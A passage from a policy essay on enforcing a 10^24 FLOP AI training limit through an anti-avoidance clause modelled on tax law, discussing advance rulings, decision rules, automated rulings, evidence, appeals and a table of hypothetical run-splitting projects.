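Developers who are unsure whether an anti-avoidance clause covers their plans could ask the enforcer for an *advance ruling*, a decision on a described project before it begins. This removes most of the uncertainty for an honest developer if the developer describes the project accurately and the enforcer answers quickly. The British rule has no formal system of advance approval. Taxpayers must apply the rule to their own returns, even if HMRC has sent no notice and the panel has given no opinion.

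Rulings can also help people game the limit. A laboratory could submit twenty versions of a project, learn which ones the enforcer would reject, and build the most powerful of the rest. The enforcer could charge for applications or refuse hypothetical questions, but that would also discourage cautious developers from asking. A favourable ruling should lapse if tests during training reveal unexpected abilities, because the enforcer could not undo its mistake later.

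If the enforcer publishes the reasons for its decisions, precedent will gradually make the clause more exact. This is one way to follow Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with principles and move towards rules. They point out that specific rules can encourage developers to comply with the wording and ignore the purpose, and that some safety requirements are ready to become rules sooner than others. But their advice is about how developers should make models safe, and a regulator can learn from companies that try different methods. An enforcer that bans irreversibly dangerous projects cannot safely learn from failures, so it makes more sense to begin with a cautious numerical limit, use the clause against attempts to get round it, and turn each common form of evasion into a new counting rule.

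Precedent grows slowly when there are few cases. The British panel's 19 published opinions took about five years, and most concern one kind of scheme, so Tax Adviser suggested a broader range would be useful. HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) says the authority publishes an opinion only if it can hide the taxpayer's identity. That would be difficult with a handful of AI laboratories, because experts could recognise their projects from a short technical description. Fuller published reasons would also make it easier for a laboratory to work out how to avoid the clause.

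### Different rules for officials

The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen proposed another way to combine firmness and judgment in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). A *conduct rule* sets out what the public must do, and a *decision rule* sets out how officials should respond when someone disobeys. Dan-Cohen imagined a society in which the public could not know the decision rules. Officials there might tell people that threats never excuse a crime, so that they would resist as firmly as they could, while judges acquitted anyone who gave in to a threat that few people could have withstood.

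Similarly, an AI enforcer could publish a limit of 10^24 FLOP and privately tell inspectors to ignore any excess below 3 per cent, to allow for counting errors. This would work only until developers found out. Laboratories employ lawyers and former officials, and after a few unpunished cases they would treat 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP as the limit. Governments would also be unlikely to let an enforcer with power over their own laboratories give its inspectors secret instructions. If those instructions were stricter than the published limit, the enforcer could punish people for conduct they had good reason to think was lawful.

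However, separating the rules for the public from the rules for officials can be useful without secrecy. Since 2019, American law has barred the public from structuring deposits and barred the IRS from seizing lawful money from those who do, and both rules are public. An AI treaty could likewise forbid a broad class of evasive arrangements but let officials impose its most severe penalties only after proving a serious danger.

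### Automated rulings

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology will eventually remove the need to choose between exact and vague laws. Lawmakers would state a general aim, such as road safety, and computers would convert it into precise instructions for each person and situation, or what they call *microdirectives*. A driver would see a speed limit calculated for the road, weather and moment. The limit would be as certain as a rule and fit its purpose as well as a standard applied by a well-informed judge.

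Roads suit this idea because a computer can learn from millions of journeys and accidents. There has been no AI catastrophe of the kind a global ban is meant to prevent, so a computer would have no examples to learn from and would have to rely on theories about danger that experts dispute. Lawmakers would also have to state their aim precisely enough for the computer to weigh safety against useful research, which would revive much of the disagreement over a vague ban.

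Automated rulings would take few resources to produce, so developers could request thousands of them and search for the most powerful design the system would approve. This would be near-threshold gaming even without a published number. A laboratory that was refused might also get no explanation it could challenge, and whoever maintained the system could change the law by updating the software. An enforcer could still use such a system to choose which projects human inspectors examine, since its mistakes would be easier to correct in that role.

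### Who could be caught below 10^24 FLOP

An anti-avoidance clause for the 10^24 FLOP limit could let the enforcer stop work that combined several training runs into one model, or one connected system, if their total compute exceeded the limit. The enforcer could punish the developer only if no reasonable engineer would have divided the work that way except to escape the limit. A laboratory that combined its runs innocently would have to stop but would face no penalty.

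The table applies this clause to some invented projects.

| Project | Total training compute | Could the enforcer stop it under the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 8 × 10^23 with a new method | 8 × 10^23 | No, because nothing is divided |
| A run of 6 × 10^23, continued later for another 6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | The counting rules already forbid it |
| Three companies train parts at 5 × 10^23 each and join them | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes, once it shows that the parts work as one system |
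| Six separate experiments of 2 × 10^23 to compare methods | 1.2 × 10^24 | No, unless the developer combines the results into one model |
| A model trained with 9 × 10^23 on answers written by an older model that took 5 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 | Only if the older model's compute counts |

The six experiments resemble the shopkeeper's deposits. Their sizes alone look suspicious, but researchers often compare methods in this way. An enforcer that acted on the pattern alone, as the IRS did, would stop much ordinary research. It should have to find a connection between the runs before acting, such as shared internal values or a plan to merge the finished models. A developer could reduce the risk of being wrongly stopped by registering the experiments in advance as separate projects.

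Training on an older model's answers is the hardest case. The new model may gain many of the older one's abilities with much less compute, but almost any new model learns from some text that other models wrote. The treaty should set in advance how much of this training counts as avoidance, because leaving that to the anti-avoidance clause would put most developers at risk of enforcement.

The clause would also not apply to the run of 8 × 10^23 if it produced a dangerous model, because the developer did not evade the limit. An anti-avoidance clause can correct for gaming, but it cannot make compute a better measure of danger.

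The enforcer could look for proof in training logs, electricity records and the models themselves, since engineers can often tell from a model's weights whether it was derived from another. Evidence of motive would come from internal messages and changes of plan, such as a decision to split a project soon after the ban took effect. Prosecutors charged the casino employee who accompanied Ratzlaf to the banks, and an AI clause could likewise cover a data centre that knowingly helped a customer disguise one large training run as several small ones. A company that rented out chips without knowing what they were for should have a defence.

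An accused laboratory would need an appeal that could succeed before the delay did much harm. As with European asset freezes, the enforcer could act first and explain afterwards. It might have five days to give its reasons and evidence, and 30 days to persuade an independent panel that the runs were probably connected. If it failed, it would have to release the project. The 30-day limit would match the deadline for the hearing that American law now offers owners of seized money. Punishment would require a second hearing and stronger proof. The draft treaty's emergency power, by contrast, lets one official change the limit itself for 30 days.

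The panel would need engineers who understand large training runs, and most such engineers work for the laboratories or may want to later. If the enforcer appointed them, as HMRC appoints the British panel, laboratories would have reason to doubt the panel's independence. Member governments could instead each nominate several candidates and draw the panel for each case by lot, excluding anyone from the home country of the accused laboratory or of its main rival. The enforcer's budget should not depend on what it collects, because paying inspectors from fines would give them the same incentive that American agencies had when they shared in seized deposits.
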